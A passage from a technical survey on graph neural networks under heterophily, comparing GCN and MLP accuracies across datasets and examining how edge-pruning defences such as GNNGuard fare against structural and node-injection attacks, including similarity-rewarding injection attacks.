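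Luan and colleagues later objected that the first theorem covers only the spread within a class. If two classes have the same mix of neighbours, averaging gives both the same centre and the classifier cannot tell them apart. Ma and colleagues state that neighbourhoods must differ between classes, but the theorem does not prove how much difference is enough. When Luan and colleagues trained GCNs and MLPs on nine datasets, the better model on all but Pubmed was the one that placed more nodes significantly closer to their own class than to others, regardless of homophily.

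The fourth assumption also needs qualifying, because nodes of the same class in real graphs have somewhat different neighbourhoods. *Understanding Heterophily for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) proves, for a random-graph model, that this variation has the same effect as multiplying the average degree by $1/(1+r\delta^2)$, where $\delta$ measures the variation. Since $r$ is proportional to the average degree, extra neighbours eventually stop helping.

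How distinctive are neighbourhoods in practice? Platonov and colleagues, in the paper that recommends adjusted homophily, propose a measure called label informativeness:

$$\mathrm{LI}=\frac{I(y_\xi,y_\eta)}{H(y_\xi)}.$$

Here $\xi$ and $\eta$ are the two ends of a random edge. $H$ is the uncertainty about the class of one end, and $I$ is how much knowing the class of the other end reduces that uncertainty. LI is 1 for a perfectly homophilous graph and also for the two-class graph in which every edge joins nodes of different classes. On synthetic graphs, GraphSAGE's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.93 with LI and 0.05 with adjusted homophily. On the altered versions of Cora made by Ma and colleagues, a GCN's accuracy correlated at 0.72 with LI and −0.31 with homophily.

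Cora has an LI of 0.59, but most real heterophilous datasets have an LI close to 0. This gives premise 3 some support, because a single cross-class edge in such a graph gives little information about a node's class. Many edges together can still be informative. In the two-class example, $h=0.25$ corresponds to an LI of only 0.19, yet 16 neighbours gave 84% accuracy.

### Models with and without edges

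The simplest test on real data compares a GCN with an MLP, its counterpart without edges. The accuracies below, in per cent, come from *EvenNet* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which trained on 60% of the nodes and averaged over ten splits. They include GPR-GNN, a model built for heterophily.

| Dataset | MLP | GCN | GCN minus MLP | GPR-GNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 74.88 | 87.19 | +12.3 | 88.34 |
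| Citeseer | 74.82 | 80.87 | +6.1 | 80.16 |
| Pubmed | 85.58 | 87.51 | +1.9 | 90.08 |
| Chameleon | 46.65 | 63.28 | +16.6 | 67.13 |
| Squirrel | 32.33 | 46.42 | +14.1 | 51.93 |
| Actor | 41.30 | 34.21 | −7.1 | 41.62 |
| Texas | 89.50 | 80.66 | −8.8 | 93.44 |
| Cornell | 90.17 | 74.09 | −16.1 | 92.45 |

Edges help the GCN more on Chameleon and Squirrel than on any of the citation networks. On Actor, Texas and Cornell, the GCN would do better with no edges, so a defence that deletes them could raise its accuracy even without an attack. The homophily ratio does not separate these two groups, since Chameleon, Squirrel and Actor all have an $h$ of 0.22 or 0.23. Ma and colleagues found that on Chameleon, nodes of the same class generally have more similar mixes of neighbours than nodes of different classes do, while on Actor the two similarities are almost equal.

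Edges may still be useful when an MLP beats a GCN. GPR-GNN beats the MLP by 3.9 points on Texas and 2.3 on Cornell, so the GCN may use the edges badly. However, each test set has only about 37 nodes, so one node changes accuracy by 2.7 points.

Similarity-based defences delete only edges between dissimilar nodes, but these make up most of the edges in some heterophilous graphs. Luan and colleagues report that the average cosine similarity between the features of linked nodes is 0.015 on Chameleon and 0.016 on Squirrel, against 0.17 on Cora. The features record which nouns an article contains, so the similarity cannot be negative. With averages this low, at most 16% of the edges can reach 0.1, the cut-off in GNNGuard's released code. GNNGuard's first layer would therefore remove at least 84% of the edges from Chameleon and Squirrel, the two graphs where edges help a GCN most. On Texas, where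 the GCN would be better off without edges, the average similarity is 0.35, and the same rule would probably keep a far larger share of them.

Other studies disagree about some of these graphs. *HeroFilter* (2025) reports that a GCN does worse than an MLP even on Chameleon (41.4% against 49.4%) and Squirrel (27.1% against 33.6%). Tuning may explain part of the disagreement. *Classic GNNs are Strong Baselines* (2024) found that three standard GNNs, once properly tuned, took the top places on five of six heterophilous graphs, ahead of specialised models.

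*Re-evaluating the Advancements of Heterophilic Graph Learning* (Luan, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives the broadest comparison with tuned models. It compares a GCN with an MLP, and a linear GCN with a linear classifier, on 27 datasets, 21 of which it classifies as heterophilous. On 10 of the 21, both graph models did worse than their counterparts without edges. On 6, both did better, and on 5 the results were mixed. By this test, premise 3 fails on fewer than half of the heterophilous datasets, at least for a GCN.

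Snap Patents is one of the mixed cases. In the full graph of 2.9 million patents, $h$ is 0.073 and the average node has nine or ten neighbours. If the cross-class edges were spread evenly over the other four classes, a node would need about 40 neighbours before the average of their features predicted its class better than its own features did. The GCN nevertheless outscored the MLP, 35.8% to 31.4%, which suggests that the cross-class edges follow a pattern. The linear GCN did not benefit from this pattern, scoring 29.7% against the linear classifier's 30.6%.

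### Chameleon and Squirrel without duplicates

The two graphs that gain most from edges are also the two with duplicate nodes, which a model can classify by matching link patterns. In Chameleon, the 92 nodes in one group all have the same 18 neighbours and a monthly traffic figure of 14,480.

Platonov and colleagues removed the duplicates, leaving 890 nodes in Chameleon and 2,223 in Squirrel, and retrained the models. FSGNN, the best model on both original graphs, fell from 77.9% to 40.6% on Chameleon and from 68.9% to 35.9% on Squirrel. They also tested a network without message passing that received each node's list of links as extra features, so it could match link patterns directly. It scored 65.5% on the original Squirrel but 38.4% on the filtered version.

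Two later comparisons, the re-evaluation by Luan and colleagues and *Making Classic GNNs Strong Baselines Across Varying Homophily* (2024), also cover the filtered graphs. The table gives accuracy in per cent for a GCN and a network that uses only the nodes' own features.

| Source | Chameleon, features only | Chameleon, GCN | Squirrel, features only | Squirrel, GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platonov and colleagues | 36.7 | 40.9 | 36.6 | 39.5 |
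| Luan and colleagues | 38.1 | 41.5 | 38.3 | 37.3 |
| *Making Classic GNNs Strong Baselines Across Varying Homophily* | 35.0 | 41.5 | 34.0 | 37.1 |

On the filtered graphs, the GCN's lead is 3 to 7 points on Chameleon, where results vary by about 4 points between splits, and −1 to 3 points on Squirrel. Most of the 14 to 17 point lead in the earlier table therefore probably came from duplicates, and deleting edges would reduce accuracy much less on the filtered graphs. A GCN may not use all the information in the edges, though. In *Efficient Dynamic Algorithms for Graph Neural Networks with Non-Linear Propagation* (2026), a specialised model called GREAD reached 44.0% on filtered Chameleon and 41.0% on filtered Squirrel, while a GCN reached 35.6% and 34.8%.

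*Learning Pseudo-Riemannian Manifolds for Heterophilic Graphs via Graph Signature* (2026) describes the filtered graphs as widely adopted, but *Learning the Graph and the Embedding Together* (2026) still uses the flawed originals and warns about the duplicates.

### Newer heterophilous datasets

Platonov and colleagues also released five new datasets. In roman-empire, the nodes are the words of the Wikipedia article on the Roman Empire, the classes are syntactic roles, and edges join words that are consecutive or grammatically dependent on each other. In amazon-ratings, edges join products often bought together, and the classes are ratings. In tolokers, edges join crowdsourcing workers who did the same task, and the aim is to predict who was banned. In questions, edges join users of a question-and-answer site, and the aim is to predict who stayed active. In minesweeper, the nodes are cells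 in a grid, some of which contain mines.

The table gives accuracy for the first two datasets and AUC (here for telling the two classes apart) for the rest, both in per cent.

| Dataset | Adjusted homophily | Features only | GCN | GraphSAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| roman-empire | −0.05 | 65.9 | 73.7 | 85.7 |
| amazon-ratings | 0.14 | 45.9 | 48.7 | 53.6 |
| minesweeper | 0.01 | 50.9 | 89.8 | 93.5 |
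| tolokers | 0.09 | 73.0 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| questions | 0.02 | 70.3 | 76.1 | 76.4 |

Edges help on all five datasets, in some cases by a wide margin. The datasets were chosen partly because their graphs are useful, so they show that cross-class edges can be informative but not how often they are. In roman-empire, only 5% of edges join words with the same role, but an edge between two different roles is strong evidence about both. For example, the word "the" is normally linked to a noun.

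The result on roman-empire also depends on the model. The GCN in the table has extra layers after each averaging step and connections that carry a node's earlier values past that step. A plain GCN reaches only 48.9% accuracy on the same graph, against 66.0% for an MLP, in the re-evaluation by Luan and colleagues. Deleting edges there would therefore appear to improve a defence built on a plain GCN, but it would lower GraphSAGE's accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

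Minesweeper shows a gap in the theory, because $h$ and LI consider only classes and cannot detect useful information in neighbours' features. The mines are placed at random, so a neighbour's class gives no information about a cell's own, and LI is 0. But each cell's features give the number of mines around it (hidden for half of the cells), so the neighbours' features are very informative.

### Fraud detection

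Edges between unlike nodes matter in fraud detection. Fraudsters often deal with honest users, who are their victims, and may also connect to them as camouflage. *Graph-Based Fraud Detection with Dual-Path Graph Filtering* (2026) names camouflage and high heterophily among the reasons most GNNs underperform on fraud graphs. *Multi-Scale Adaptive Neighborhood Awareness Transformer For Graph Fraud Detection* (Lv, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents a model designed to cope with differences in homophily between fraudulent and benign nodes.

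Simple averaging is a poor way to use these edges. Suppose 10% of accounts are fraudulent, every account has ten neighbours, and fraudsters link only to honest accounts. All of a fraudster's neighbours are honest, but so are 89% of an honest account's neighbours, so averaging over neighbours gives similar results for both. Comparing an account with its neighbours can reveal more. Receiving many small payments is normal for a shop surrounded by other shops, but may be suspicious for an account surrounded by private individuals. A defence that deleted edges between dissimilar accounts would make that comparison impossible.

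According to *CAMERA* (2026), the detector GHRN prunes heterophilous edges, while another, BWGNN, relies on spectral filters. Both need labelled examples of fraud. The dual-path method handles structural anomalies separately from feature similarity and applies its low-pass filter to a new graph that links similar nodes. It was designed for financial data, but much of the research in this area does not focus on such data. According to *FinFraudBench* (2026), two of the most widely used fraud benchmarks, YelpChi and Amazon, are not financial datasets.

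A fraudster's link to a victim is evidence of the fraud, while a link to a reputable account made for camouflage is in effect a structural attack. Both join a fraudulent account to an honest one, so a filter based only on how dissimilar the two accounts are cannot reliably delete the camouflage link and keep the link to the victim.

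## How defended models perform under attack on heterophilous graphs

Accuracy on clean graphs measures how much a defence loses by deleting edges, but not how well the defended model resists attack. The largest test of resistance is the benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, which took 453,461 training runs. About 354,500 were used to tune the models, and the rest to test seven attacks on four undefended and nine defended models.

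Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed are homophilous. The benchmark labels Chameleon and Squirrel, two networks of Wikipedia articles, heterophilous, but both are close to randomly wired, so it includes no strongly heterophilous graph. It also uses the original versions of these two networks, which contain duplicate nodes. The sixth graph, the large citation network ogbn-arxiv, provides no evidence about defences because only three attacks and two undefended models finished within the 120-hour limit.

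Each test works as follows:

1. Train the model with 10% of the nodes and tune it on another 10%, using the clean graph.
2. Choose 50 target nodes that the model classifies correctly: the 10 with the most neighbours, the 10 with the fewest, the 10 it classifies most confidently, the 10 it classifies least confidently, and 10 at random.
3. Attack one target at a time by changing one to five edges.
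4. Classify the target again, either with the same model (evasion) or after retraining on the altered graph (poisoning).

The result is a flip rate, the share of initially correct targets that the model gets wrong after the attack. Most of the reported rates are based on 750 attacks, from five data splits with three runs each.

Besides Nettack and GOttack, the attacks include four that use gradients (FGA, PGD, PR-BCD and SGA) and a nearly random baseline called L¹D-RND. The baseline adds or removes an edge with equal probability. When it adds one, it links the target to the highest-degree node in a random sample.

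GNNGuard was the best defence on the homophilous graphs. A single changed edge flipped 5.0% of its targets under evasion and 5.9% under poisoning. Five changed edges flipped 17.6%, averaged over both settings. On Cora under evasion, one changed edge flipped 7.4% of GNNGuard's targets and 26.7% of an undefended GCN's, averaged over the seven attacks.

### GNNGuard's zero on Chameleon

On Chameleon, GNNGuard had a flip rate of 0.00% for every attack and budget, under both evasion and poisoning. Ngo and colleagues explain that GNNGuard had deleted all the edges. This is consistent with the low similarity between linked articles in Chameleon, where at least 84% of the edges fall below the cut-off in GNNGuard's released code.

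GNNGuard deletes the attacker's edges along with the genuine ones, so it has to classify each article by its own features, as an MLP does. Its predictions are therefore the same as before the attack. Retraining on a slightly different graph usually changes a few predictions even when the attack fails. Here it changed none, so the graph evidently had no influence on training either.

The drawback is lower accuracy before any attack. In the EvenNet experiments, an MLP classified 46.7% of Chameleon's test nodes correctly and a GCN 63.3%. If GNNGuard performs like the MLP, its accuracy on the clean graph is about 17 percentage points below the GCN's. The flip rate doesn't measure this loss, because nodes that the model already misclassifies are never targeted.

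GNNGuard is also less secure than a real MLP, which cannot use edges, because GNNGuard still accepts any edge between sufficiently similar nodes. If an attacker linked a target to a sufficiently similar article, that article would be the target's only remaining neighbour. GNNGuard's weighting formula would then split the total weight equally between the target and this neighbour, so a single edge could have a large effect. None of the seven attacks searches for such articles.

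The result on Squirrel is harder to explain. GNNGuard's average flip rate there was 31.4% under both evasion and poisoning. Five of the seven attacks flipped 35.7% of targets with one edge, and four of those five flipped exactly the same share with five edges. Damage normally grows with the number of adversarial edges and changes at least slightly after retraining. The standard deviation was 28 points, which suggests that some runs lost most of their targets and others lost few or none. An implementation fault is possible, so the average is weak evidence about whether GNNGuard is safe or fragile on Squirrel.

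### When a flip rate is low enough to beat an MLP

An MLP has a flip rate of zero by design, so a low flip rate is only an achievement if the model is also more accurate than an MLP. Let $a$ be a graph model's accuracy on the clean graph, $f$ its flip rate and $m$ the accuracy of an MLP. If the targets are typical of the test set and the attack never corrects an error, the model's accuracy on attacked nodes is $a(1-f)$. It beats the MLP only if

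$$f<1-\frac{m}{a}.$$

The table applies this to accuracies from experiments described earlier, all in per cent. The two Cora figures come from different studies.

| Graph | MLP | GCN | Break-even flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 62.1 | 82.6 | 25 |
| Chameleon | 46.7 | 63.3 | 26 |
| Squirrel | 32.3 | 46.4 | 30 |
| Chameleon without duplicates | 36.7 | 40.9 | 10 |
| Squirrel without duplicates | 36.6 | 39.5 | 7 |

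In the benchmark, changing one edge flips an undefended GCN's predictions for an average of 26.7% of target nodes on Cora, 36.9% on Chameleon and 38.9% on Squirrel. All three rates are above break-even, so the GCN would do worse on attacked nodes than a model that ignores the graph. GNNGuard's rate on Cora is 7.4%, well below break-even, so the defended model still benefits from using the edges. On average, it still benefits after five changes, when about 22% of its Cora targets flip under evasion.

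On Chameleon and Squirrel, most of a graph model's lead over the MLP comes from duplicate nodes. Without them, the lead is so small that an attack would cancel it by flipping one in ten target nodes from correct to wrong.

These thresholds are approximate. The Wikipedia accuracies come from models trained on more labels than the benchmark allows, and 40 of the benchmark's 50 targets have extreme degree or confidence, so they are not typical of the test set. An MLP may also be more accurate on nodes that are easy for a graph model than it is overall. Testing both models on the same nodes would give a more reliable comparison.

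### What the figures for GRAND and RUNG measure

The table gives the average flip rate, in per cent, over the seven attacks with one changed edge. GCN-Jaccard is missing because an implementation error left it without results on Chameleon and Squirrel.

| Defence | Cora, evasion | Chameleon, evasion | Chameleon, poisoning | Squirrel, evasion | Squirrel, poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (GCN) | 26.7 | 36.9 | 43.8 | 38.9 | 41.6 |
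| GNNGuard | 7.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 31.4 | 31.4 |
| RUNG | 18.6 | 1.3 | 12.3 | 1.7 | 13.6 |
| GRAND | 16.3 | 2.3 | 4.8 | 4.4 | 9.5 |
| ElasticGNN | 22.5 | 13.0 | 22.9 | 15.6 | 25.1 |
| GARNET | 18.9 | 13.7 | 26.1 | 13.0 | 21.9 |
| GCORN | 22.3 | 15.3 | 16.5 | 18.1 | 19.9 |
| RobustGCN | 26.8 | 25.0 | 31.6 | 26.3 | 33.7 |
| NoisyGNN | 23.7 | 45.9 | 49.8 | 57.4 | 61.8 |

The main text of the benchmark names RUNG the best defence on heterophilous graphs, but an appendix describes RUNG as unstable there and says that GRAND deteriorates sharply. The appendix treats lower numbers as worse results, and its summary tables are labelled "Higher is better". But the numbers are flip rates, so higher is better only for the attacker. The detailed results confirm that the summary reports flip rates. On Cora, the seven attacks flip between 11.9% and 34.1% of GRAND's targets, and the seven rates average 16.3%,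 the figure given in the summary.

GRAND therefore has 83% fewer flips on heterophilous graphs (3.33%) than on homophilous ones (19.05%). The same correction reverses the appendix's other conclusions. Under poisoning, GARNET's flips increase from 19.47% to 24.02%, which the appendix presents as an improvement. NoisyGNN is the worst defence on Chameleon and Squirrel, where the summary tables mark it as the best, and it loses more targets than an undefended GCN.

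RUNG has the lowest flip rate on Squirrel under evasion, but GRAND does better under poisoning on both Chameleon and Squirrel. Neither result shows that the defence works. RUNG down-weights or deletes edges between nodes whose features differ greatly, and both graphs have many such edges, so it may be robust for the same reason as GNNGuard. Clean accuracy close to an MLP's would support that explanation.

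Nettack flips 0.3% of RUNG's Squirrel targets under evasion and 6.5% under poisoning. Some of the difference may come from retraining alone, because 10 of the 50 targets are the nodes that the model only just classifies correctly, and a new training run could lose a few of them without any attack. Retraining on the unaltered graph would measure this effect, but the benchmark's procedure does not include this control.

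### Are heterophilous graphs safer?

Ngo and colleagues report that attacks on defended models flip fewer target predictions on heterophilous graphs than on homophilous ones. As the attack budget increases from one edge to five, the average flip rate rises from 16.1% to 23.3% on the heterophilous graphs Chameleon and Squirrel, and from 20.1% to 40.8% on the homophilous graphs. They suggest the difference arises because neighbourhoods in heterophilous graphs are less uniform even before an attack.

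The results for undefended models do not support that explanation at the smallest budget, where a one-edge attack flips 34.0% of targets on heterophilous graphs and 27.8% on homophilous ones. The order reverses only at larger budgets. With five edges, the rates are 46.9% on heterophilous graphs and 52.2% on homophilous ones.

The averages for defended models also depend on which defences they include. The figures of 16.1% and 20.1% match the detailed tables when NoisyGNN is left out. With NoisyGNN included, the averages for one-edge attacks are 20.8% on the heterophilous graphs and 20.5% on the homophilous ones, so the difference almost disappears. For five-edge attacks a gap remains, roughly 27% against 41%.

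Node degree may explain part of that remaining gap. The average node has about 4 neighbours in Cora, 32 in Chameleon and 83 in Squirrel, so five new edges can more than double a typical neighbourhood in Cora but add only 6% to one in Squirrel. Degree also matters within a single graph. On Cora, the three strongest attacks made undefended models misclassify 88% of targets with one neighbour and 6% of those with 14.

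The strongest attack also differs between graphs. Nettack is the strongest attack on undefended models on the homophilous graphs, but on Squirrel it flips only 1.9% of a GCN's targets with one edge, while PR-BCD flips 69.9%. An average over attacks can therefore be low because several of them barely work on that graph, so a defender should care more about the strongest attack than about the average.

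Even the strongest standard attack can make a model look more robust than it is. On Cora, two changes by the nearly random baseline L¹D-RND flipped 63.5% of GRAND's targets under evasion, while the best of the six more elaborate attacks flipped 30.0%. Ngo and colleagues suggest that this is partly because L¹D-RND deliberately links targets to high-degree nodes. GRAND's low flip rates under the other attacks were partly due to those attacks being poorly suited to it.

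### GNNGuard on FB100 and Snap Patents

Zhu and colleagues report accuracy instead of flip rates and include an MLP, so their results are easier to interpret. They let Nettack make as many changes as the target has neighbours. The table gives percentage accuracy on the target nodes.

| Graph | GNNGuard, clean | GNNGuard, Nettack | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| FB100 | 67.22 | 0.56 | 57.78 |
| Snap Patents | 28.33 | 9.44 | 30.00 |

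On FB100, GNNGuard beats the MLP by more than nine points before the attack, so it must be using some edges. After the attack, it misclassifies almost every target. Its filter evidently kept enough adversarial edges for Nettack to succeed, even though Nettack was not designed to evade it.

On Snap Patents, the one strongly heterophilous graph of the two, GNNGuard is slightly less accurate than the MLP even without an attack. Under attack, it misclassifies at least two thirds of the targets it had classified correctly. The edges it keeps don't improve its accuracy but still leave it open to attack. This is worse than on Chameleon, where GNNGuard gives up the benefit of the graph but avoids the standard attacks.

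GNNGuard does much better on FB100 under Metattack, which spreads its changes over the whole graph, than under Nettack. Its accuracy under Metattack is 60.89%, still above the MLP's. The attack's budget is 20% of the edges. If it only adds edges and spreads them evenly, each node gains about 15, while the average node already has 77. Nettack can double a single target's number of neighbours. The defence can therefore look adequate or useless on the same graph, depending on how concentrated the changes are.

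### Over-robustness

If edges carry information about a node's class, enough new edges should eventually change the best guess of that class, so a prediction that never changes is not always desirable. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, call a model over-robust when its prediction stays the same after the true class should have changed.

Both definitions compare a model $f$ with a reference classifier $g$ that represents the correct answer. Let $G$ be the clean graph and $G'$ the altered one. In both cases, the model initially classifies the node in question correctly, so $f(G)=g(G)$.

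- $G'$ is an adversarial example if the correct answer stays the same but the model's prediction changes: $g(G')=g(G)$ and $f(G')\ne g(G)$.
- $G'$ is an over-robust example if the correct answer changes but the model's prediction stays the same: $g(G')\ne g(G)$ and $f(G')=g(G)$.

A classifier that gives every node the same class has no adversarial examples, because its prediction never changes, but it can still have many over-robust examples. The same reasoning applies to an MLP when an attacker changes only edges, and to GNNGuard on Chameleon as long as it deletes every edge.

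The correct answer is usually unknown on real graphs, so Gosch and colleagues generated synthetic ones where they could calculate the most probable class. Each graph has two classes and 1,000 nodes. To imitate Cora, they connected two nodes of the same class with probability 0.63% and two nodes of different classes with probability 0.15%, so a neighbour is 4.2 times as likely to belong to the node's own class as to the other.

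Suppose a node of class A has three neighbours, all in class A. Each neighbour adds $\ln 4.2\approx1.44$ to the log-odds of class A. The node's own features, if moderately informative, typically add another 1.13, for a total of about 5.43. Each new edge to a class B node subtracts 1.44. After three such edges the total is still positive, at 1.13, but a fourth lowers it to −0.31, making class B more probable. A model is fragile if it changes its prediction after one edge, and over-robust if it still predicts A after the fourth.

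Gosch and colleagues found that all the GNNs they examined were over-robust for many nodes, although the models also had adversarial examples. Over-robustness made up a considerable part of what a conventional test would count as robustness. Adding label propagation, which spreads the known labels along the edges, reduced over-robustness without lowering accuracy or adversarial robustness. They also proved that, when classifying a newly added node, the most accurate possible classifier is also optimally robust in this sense, so robustness does not inherently require ignoring useful edges.

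Whether over-robustness is a fault depends on what the new edges represent. False citations do not change a paper's subject, so a classifier is right to ignore them. But if a fraudster takes over an honest account and starts contacting victims, the new edges are evidence that the account has changed, and a model that relies on its old features will miss this. The synthetic graphs are homophilous, so results on them do not show how common over-robustness is under heterophily.

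### What a fair test must report

The most important addition to a flip rate is accuracy on the same sample of test nodes before and after the attack, including nodes that the model misclassifies from the start. The accuracy of an MLP trained on the same split should also be reported. The shares of genuine and adversarial edges that the defence deletes would show whether the model filters edges selectively or has stopped using the graph. For poisoning attacks, retraining on the unaltered graph would show how many predictions change without an attack.

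Results should also list each attack separately and give its budget relative to the target's degree. Chameleon and Squirrel need their duplicate nodes removed, and even then they cannot substitute for a strongly heterophilous graph such as Snap Patents.

Finally, defences should be tested against attackers who know about them. Ngo and colleagues tested an adaptive version of PR-BCD on ElasticGNN and RobustGCN and describe the differences from the standard version as marginal. But neither defence deletes edges below a fixed similarity threshold, as GNNGuard does, and the benchmark leaves out attacks designed around a defence's central mechanism. Its results for GNNGuard therefore apply only to attackers who don't try to choose similar neighbours.

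## Attacks that keep neighbours similar

Premise 4 is that the attacker does not adapt by choosing neighbours that resemble the target. Most attacks discussed so far do not test this premise, because their designers targeted undefended models. Injection attacks can test it directly, since the attacker writes the new nodes' features and can try to make them resemble the target's.

### Why injected nodes drift away from their targets

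Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability*, began by comparing injection with changes to existing edges. They proved that injection can do at least as much damage to an undefended linear GNN with the same budget or a smaller one. The proof imitates each added edge. Where an edge attacker would link the target $u$ to a node $v$, the injector adds a new node $w$, links it to both, and gives it features that have the same effect on the prediction for $u$. For a one-layer model these are the features of $v$, scaled down if $v$ has more than one neighbour:

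$$x_w=\sqrt{\frac{3}{d_v+2}}\;x_v .$$

The injector can then keep adjusting $x_w$ to do more damage, which an edge attacker cannot do with $x_v$. Chen and colleagues adjust the features with projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes them in small steps and keeps them within the range found in the original graph.

These adjustments make the new node less like its target. In the feature model that Chen and colleagues analyse, a node in a three-class graph has a 1 for its own class and −0.5 for each of the others. Suppose the target belongs to class A and the injected node starts as a copy of a class B node, (−0.5, 1, −0.5). Its cosine similarity to the target is −0.5. PGD pushes the entry for A down and the other two up. The first two entries are already at their limits, so only the third can change, and the node becomes (−0.5, 1, 1), with a similarity of −0.82. It now combines the features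 of both wrong classes, which no genuine node does.

A similarity-based defence can easily remove such a node's edges. GNNGuard deletes edges between dissimilar nodes inside the network. In the experiments, it almost completely stopped injection attacks, but ordinary edge attacks still did some damage.

### Rewarding similarity

To make injected nodes harder to filter out, Chen and colleagues measure how well each node fits its surroundings. They define the node-centric homophily of node $u$ as the similarity between its own features and a weighted sum of its neighbours' features:

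$$h_u=\mathrm{sim}(r_u,x_u),\qquad r_u=\sum_{j\in\mathcal N(u)}\frac{x_j}{\sqrt{d_j d_u}} .$$

Unlike the homophily ratio $h$, this uses no labels, so an attacker who knows few labels can still compute it. An attack is "homophily unnoticeable" if it barely changes the distribution of $h_u$ over the graph,

$$m(\mathcal H_G,\mathcal H_{\hat G})\le\Delta_{\mathcal H},$$

where $\mathcal H_G$ and $\mathcal H_{\hat G}$ are the distributions before and after the attack, $m$ is a distance between distributions and $\Delta_{\mathcal H}$ is the largest shift allowed.

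Enforcing this as a strict limit after the optimisation would simply remove all the injected edges. Chen and colleagues instead build similarity into the attacker's goal. Their harmonious adversarial objective (HAO) is

$$\min_{\hat G}\ \mathcal L_{\mathrm{atk}}(\hat G)-\frac{\lambda}{|V_{\mathrm{atk}}|}\sum_{w\in V_{\mathrm{atk}}}h_w ,$$

where $V_{\mathrm{atk}}$ is the set of injected nodes and $\lambda$ sets how much similarity counts relative to damage.

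An attacker can make an injected node more similar to its target with little loss of attack strength when some features have little to do with class. Suppose a target has features (1, 0, 2), where the first is typical of class A, the second of class B, and the third is equally common in both. An injected node with features (0, 2, 0) pushes the target towards class B but has a similarity of 0 to it. Changing the node to (0, 2, 2) raises the similarity to 0.63. If a linear classifier ignores the third feature, the changed node pushes the target towards class B just as strongly as before.

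### Results on Cora

Chen and colleagues injected 60 nodes into Cora, each with up to 20 edges, which increased the number of edges by 23%. In these evasion attacks, the attacker optimised against a three-layer GCN without knowing which defence was in place. The five attacks differ mainly in how they choose where to attach the new nodes. PGD attaches them at random, MetaGIA and AGIA use gradients, and TDGIA and ATDGIA use rules for finding vulnerable nodes.

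The table shows the percentage accuracy of the best defence of each kind against each attack. "Combined" defences use at least two forms of protection, such as a similarity filter, adversarial training (training on deliberately perturbed features) or layer normalisation (rescaling each node's vector to a standard range).

| Attack | Similarity-based, without HAO | Similarity-based, with HAO | Combined, without HAO | Combined, with HAO |
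|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 83.08 | 52.60 | 85.74 | 77.99 |
| MetaGIA | 83.61 | 49.25 | 85.86 | 76.80 |
| AGIA | 83.44 | 47.24 | 85.78 | 75.25 |
| TDGIA | 83.44 | 56.95 | 85.72 | 79.45 |
| ATDGIA | 83.07 | 42.18 | 85.39 | 76.87 |

On the clean graph, the best similarity-based defence reaches 85.74% accuracy, the best combined defence 87.29%, and an MLP 61.75%. Without HAO, no attack lowers the accuracy of the similarity-based defences by more than three points. Once HAO is added, every attack pushes them below the MLP, so a defender would do better to ignore the graph. GNNGuard's accuracy under PGD falls from 83.08% to 44.02% when the attacker adds HAO.

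Under the strongest HAO attacks, the best similarity-based defence also scores lower than an MLP on the three other graphs in the same test. The gap is smallest on Citeseer, where the defence scores 60.91% and the MLP 65.55%.

Chen and colleagues report that HAO's similarity reward weakens attacks on undefended models, and increasingly so as $\lambda$ grows. HAO also weakens MetaGIA against RobustGCN, a defence that does not compare neighbours' features. RobustGCN's accuracy under this attack is 63.53% without HAO and 69.83% with it. An attacker who doesn't know whether the target model filters edges therefore can't be sure that HAO will help. Averaged over all the models tested on Cora, HAO still makes each attack stronger, by 1.6 to 6.3 points.

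The combined defences do much better. Under each attack, at least one keeps 75% accuracy or more, but the best one varies by attack. A faster version of GNNGuard with adversarial training and layer normalisation keeps 75.25% under AGIA with HAO but drops to 69.49% under MetaGIA with HAO. A GCN with the same additions but no similarity filter never falls below 69.25%. So the filter adds almost nothing in the worst case, and mainly helps against attackers who don't try to evade it.

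### The pruning theorem on graphs with cross-class edges

Chen and colleagues also prove a theorem about why pruning works against ordinary injection. The defence finds the least similar pair of linked nodes in the clean graph and uses their similarity as its threshold:

$$s_G=\min_{(u,v)\in E}\mathrm{sim}(x_u,x_v).$$

The defence then deletes every edge with similarity at or below $s_G$. According to the theorem, an injection attack built by imitating an edge attack and then optimising the features does no more damage to this defence than the original edge attack.

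The theorem assumes that features depend only on class:

$$x_u=\frac{C}{C-1}\,\mathrm{onehot}(y_u)-\frac{1}{C-1}\mathbf 1 .$$

Two nodes of the same class then have a cosine similarity of 1. For two nodes of different classes, the dot product is $-C/(C-1)^2$ and each vector has squared length $C/(C-1)$, so the similarity is $-1/(C-1)$. A single genuine cross-class edge therefore sets $s_G=-1/(C-1)$, and the rule deletes every cross-class edge in the graph. If there are no genuine cross-class edges, $s_G$ is 1 and the rule deletes every edge.

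| Graph, with features as in the theorem | Classes | $s_G$ | Genuine edges deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cross-class edges | any | 1 | 100% |
| Cora | 7 | −0.17 | 20% |
| Snap Patents | 5 | −0.25 | 87% |
| Every edge crosses classes | 2 | −1 | 100% |

The theorem compares the damage from two attacks on a defended model. It does not measure how much accuracy the model loses from the defence itself. That loss could be large on a heterophilous graph with informative cross-class edges.

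A defence that deletes only edges with similarity strictly below $s_G$ would keep every genuine edge. But an attacker could inject a node with the ordinary features of another class and connect it to the target. If the graph has a genuine cross-class edge, the injected node's similarity to the target would be exactly $s_G$, so the defence would keep its edge too.

The proof also has a gap that matters for real features. Chen and colleagues dismiss the case where both the injected edge and the edge it imitates are more similar than $s_G$ as "unlikely to happen", because the attacker would continue to optimise. But an attacker using HAO deliberately stops earlier. On Cora, roughly a tenth of linked pairs of papers share no words, so with raw word features $s_G$ is 0 and an injected paper can pass by sharing one word with its target. In their experiments, Chen and colleagues used higher thresholds,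 usually 0.1, which they chose by testing on clean and attacked graphs.

Another of their results suggests that nodes with low homophily are easier to attack unnoticed. In a two-class version of the same model, an injected node $w$ can change the prediction for a target with $d$ neighbours only if

$$\mathrm{sim}(x_u,x_w)\le-\alpha\sqrt{\frac{d}{d+1}}\,(\tau+\beta\gamma).$$

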